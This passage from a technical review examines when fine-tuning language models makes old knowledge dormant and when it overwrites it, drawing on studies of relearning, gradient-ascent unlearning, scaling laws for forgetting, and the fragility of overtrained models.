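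The experiment provides no such support for low rank. Luo and colleagues didn't measure the rank of their updates, but random pushes should spread a change over many directions. That fits the growth in rank that Biderman and colleagues saw during long training.

### Relearning the deleted rules

To test recovery, Luo and colleagues retrained the network on the full grammar, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of the rules the network used, and compared this with the count for a new network starting from random weights.

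After the old behaviour had disappeared but before the representations decayed, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. This advantage shrank as fine-tuning went on. Starting from the last checkpoint, the network still relearned the top-level rules faster than a new network, but it took longer than a new network to learn the rules at the other three levels.

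Slower relearning need not mean that fine-tuning erased the rules, because retraining first has to undo the network's habit of avoiding them.

By the last checkpoint, a simple classifier could no longer recover the relevant symbols from the network's internal states, which is better evidence of real loss than the relearning time. But the researchers had trained the classifier only on kept rules, so it might miss information the network now stored in a different form. The relearning times also come from a single run.

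### A language lost within 1,000 steps

In a test with real text, overwriting happened much sooner. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million weights for 100,000 steps on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone, and within 100 steps it had almost stopped writing French.

When training returned to bilingual text after 100 steps of fine-tuning on English, the model's French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, the model relearned French almost as slowly as a model trained only on English learned it. This comparison accounts for anything English teaches a model about French. English training only 1% as long as pretraining had therefore overwritten most of the French.

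The fine-tuning wasn't especially aggressive, since its learning rate was the lowest one reached in pretraining. But this was one fine-tuning run of a very small model. The researchers also fine-tuned two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only certain formatting styles. With these models, they saw the two separate phases only in some cases, and they didn't test relearning.

### Reversible and irreversible unlearning

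Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found a similar divide in larger models that they had trained to forget. Their main experiments used Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, with scientific abstracts and computer code. They handled up to 100 removal requests one after another using gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the chosen text worse. They then briefly retrained the model on the removed text.

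The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the text to be removed and 65.5% on similar text to be kept. The table shows accuracy (%) after unlearning and then after retraining.

| Learning rate | Requests | Removed text | Kept text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8, then 80.8 | 14.4, then 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3, then 70.5 | 36.1, then 58.7 |
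| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 |

After 100 requests, the model was practically useless at every learning rate, but at the two lower rates it recovered completely. Its recovery on kept text is more informative than its recovery on removed text, because the retraining data didn't include the kept text. This recovery shows that the model regained its general ability to predict such text, but it doesn't show that particular facts survived.

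Xu and colleagues also examined the model's internal states in several ways:

- PCA similarity shows whether the main direction in which a layer's states vary still points the same way, with 1 meaning no change.
- The mean PCA distance is how far the states have shifted, on average over the layers, in the plane of the original model's two main directions.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of a layer's states before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1.
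- Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight.

After a single request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1. After 100 requests, the mean PCA distance on the removed text was 9.6 at the lowest learning rate, 11.5 at the middle one and 133 at the highest. Retraining reduced these distances to 2.1, 1.4 and 105. So even before retraining, PCA distance distinguished the irreversible case, at the highest learning rate, from the two reversible ones, which accuracy alone could hardly do.

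It doesn't provide a general threshold, though. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the weights that most influenced the removed text. The distance was 11.8, about the same as in a fully reversible case, but retraining raised accuracy on the removed text only from 37.8% to 46.9%. This time they had retrained on kept text, whereas in their main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the removed text restored performance. Whether a loss looks reversible therefore depends partly on the retraining data.

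The failed recoveries don't fully establish that training overwrote the knowledge either. Xu and colleagues limited the amount of retraining data and didn't compare the model with one that had never seen the removed text. Their results show that brief retraining failed, but not that relearning the text would take as much training as learning it for the first time.

Retraining may have caused some of the damage. In one run at the highest learning rate, with six requests and extra training on kept text, the model still had 77.0% accuracy on the removed text after unlearning, but retraining on that text lowered it to 61.6%.

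### The amount and kind of new data

The amount of new text affects forgetting too. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fully fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, in 1,500 runs. Kalajdzievski's formula for forgetting uses the number of trained parameters and steps. Theirs uses the model's size N, the number of different fine-tuning tokens D, and the share p of the training mix that comes from pretraining text:

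pretraining loss after = loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + Bp)N]^α + E

The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. The formula predicted the final loss with an average error of about 0.5%. For scientific papers, the fitted constants imply roughly these increases in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens:

| Model size | No old text | 1% old text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million weights | 0.68 | 0.22 |
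| 1.27 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Using 100 times as much new text multiplies the middle term of the formula by about 1.6 for Wikipedia, 4 for scientific papers and 7.6 for mathematics exercises. Unlike Wikipedia, the exercises don't resemble the pretraining data, so the damage from extra data grows faster when the new text is less like the pretraining data.

The constant E adds about 0.05 to 0.06 to the loss for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining. Continuing to train on pretraining text at that rate would also raise the loss, so some of the measured forgetting is not caused by the new data.

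New data can also contradict old knowledge rather than just omit it. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level of their grammar, the network could at first use only the structure below that level. It then had to relearn the changed level and everything above it, which took longer when the change was lower down. But Luo and colleagues measured how well the network adapted to the new rules, so the result doesn't show whether the old ones were erased.

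### Mixing in old data

In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, mixing 1% pretraining text into the fine-tuning data prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected learning. In one example, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text by the time it did best on the new text. That is at most about 0.01% of what models of this kind saw in pretraining, far too little to teach the model its old knowledge again, so it must have helped preserve knowledge the model still had.

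The random drift that Luo and colleagues described may explain why a small amount of old text is enough to protect old knowledge. Without any old text in the training data, nothing opposes drift that damages that knowledge, but even a little pushes against the drift whenever the loss on the old text rises.

Mixing old data into fine-tuning also reduces forgetting at high learning rates. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English until they reached a set loss, then on Spanish until they reached the same loss. Without English text in the Spanish training, a lower learning rate caused less forgetting. With English text mixed in, a high rate caused little forgetting and shortened the training.

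Individual facts may need more protection than general language ability. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, mixing in 20% of the old questions only partly protected the biographical facts. Training on facts about other people does little to preserve an arbitrary fact about one person, while almost any English text gives the model practice with the same grammar and common words.

None of these experiments with mixed data included a recovery test. Bethune and colleagues report that their smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, meaning that the loss on old text rose most of the way back to its level early in pretraining. A model's loss can rise that far because it stops using knowledge it still stores, so the figure doesn't mean that fine-tuning overwrote 80% of its knowledge.

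### A hundred passes over the same pages

LoRA's limit on rank doesn't prevent a collapse in long training. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained a Llama model with a billion weights for 100 passes over the Wikipedia pages of 100 people and places. The pages were recent enough to contain some new facts. The LoRA updates had rank 64 and applied to only two attention matrices in each layer.

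The researchers asked questions about each page and measured what share of the correct answer's words the model produced. This score peaked at 37–38% in passes 3 to 5 and then fell to 20–23%. Their other results with the same model imply a starting score of about 30%, so the model ended up worse than before training. On general multiple-choice tests, its accuracy fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes and stayed there.

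Mousavi and colleagues call the loss of general abilities irreversible, but they didn't try to reverse it. The model's perplexity fell early and stayed low. If it could still predict pages that state the answers, the facts may have been in its weights even when it failed to answer questions about them. Scores on the general tests were also close to chance, and the training text contained no questions in the format of those tests. The model may therefore have become worse at answering questions in that format, as well as losing an unknown amount of knowledge.

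In shorter runs, a KL penalty towards the original model preserved general abilities but prevented nearly all learning of the new facts.

### Forgetting in released models

Most ordinary post-training seems to cause less forgetting than these experiments did. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after further training, on about 100 sets of questions. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before but not after, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others in an overall score.

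They also corrected for lucky guesses. If a question has k options, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer will lose some correct answers by chance:

expected share = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, this comes to 2% of all questions.

After the correction, instruction tuning and continued pretraining on code or mathematics generally caused forgetting on less than 20% of questions, and often less than 10%. In instruction tuning, knowledge of facts and culture suffered most. Larger models usually forgot less. Models trained heavily on reasoning about code forgot the most, which the researchers link to the narrow training data.

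Harmon and colleagues didn't retrain any models, and they say a model may still store an answer it no longer gives. Their examples support this, since some code models answered a factual question and then added code, or put the answer inside a program. Showing a code model a few sample questions and answers reduced the problem. Such samples contain almost no information about the answers to other questions, so the model must have kept some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

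Mixing the old and new weights didn't reliably help. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, mixing in even a small share of the base model's weights lowered performance. But Wang found that this model's weights had moved very far from the base model's. After such a large change, a mixture may work like neither model, so the lower performance doesn't show that the old knowledge is gone.

### When longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

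The same fine-tuning can do more damage to a model that has had more pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it did about 3% worse than that version at following instructions and 2% worse on science questions.

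This reversal didn't appear in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but they may not have been trained long enough. The smaller model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per weight, while the larger models reached only about 430.

Versions saved from one training run also differ in their learning rate, which falls during pretraining. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained separate small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model was trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. With enough noise, the models with the most pretraining were worse than those with less.

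When models were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate, perplexity on web text also eventually got worse as pretraining increased. Choosing the best learning rate for the new task didn't prevent this on four of six datasets.

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network that multiplies by two matrices and learns the strongest directions of its task first. Learning a direction of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But noise in the weights now disturbs that direction as well, at an expected cost of cσ, where c grows with the network's width and the square of the noise. In the idealised case, learning the direction therefore changes the noisy network's loss by

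cσ − σ²

If c is 0.5, learning a direction of strength 3 lowers the loss by 7.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Longer pretraining adds ever weaker directions, and eventually each new one adds more loss under noise than it removes. The researchers prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays the problem, but the network then learns less of the new task.

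How much a model forgets during fine-tuning may depend on how pretraining ends as well as how long it lasts. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that lowering the learning rate during pretraining increases the curvature of the loss. In SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped exactly when pretraining began to lower the rate. Watts and colleagues found that a higher peak pretraining rate gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, even when it made the base model slightly worse. In their 60-million-weight models, sharpness-aware pretraining also delayed the point at which more pretraining became harmful.

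Updates of the same size may therefore be safe for one model and harmful for another. These pretraining studies show that scores fall further after longer pretraining, but none tested whether the knowledge also becomes harder to restore.

### Where the transition lies

No one has found the point at which ordinary fine-tuning overwrites knowledge in a large language model. The experiments on small models suggest that the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is a poor guide to when this happens. The table compares the bilingual model with Zheng and colleagues' biography model. The last two columns estimate how far a single weight could move if updates pushed it steadily in one direction, and if they pushed it in random directions.

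| Old knowledge and fine-tuning | Result of retraining | Steady pushes | Random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 100 steps at 0.00006 | Almost immediate recovery | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Biographies, 62,500 steps at 0.000005 | 96% accuracy on held-out questions | 0.31 | 0.0013 |
| French, 1,000 steps at 0.00006 | Almost as slow as first learning | 0.06 | 0.0019 |

The estimate for steady pushes is highest for the biographies, but the model retained them. The estimate for random pushes ranks the three cases correctly, as Luo and colleagues' account of drift predicts.

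The unlearning results also fit this pattern. In Xu and colleagues' four gradient-ascent runs, recovery falls steadily as the number of requests times the squared learning rate rises. Using the unsquared learning rate ranks the runs incorrectly, because the run with six requests then has the lowest product but only the third-best recovery.

These comparisons are too rough to give a threshold. They cover only seven settings, with different models and tests, and retraining at a high learning rate may have made the worst unlearning results look more permanent than they were. How far training can go before it overwrites knowledge also varies between tasks. The grammar network kept its representations for orders of magnitude longer than it kept its old behaviour, while the bilingual model lost most of its French between 100 and 1,000 steps.

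A direct test would fine-tune copies of a large model at several learning rates, with and without old data, and retrain each copy from many checkpoints. It would also need a comparison model that had never learned the old material, which would take a lot of compute to train at that scale. For facts, researchers could get that comparison with less compute by adding invented facts to one model's pretraining text and leaving them out of another's. This would not work for broad abilities such as a language.
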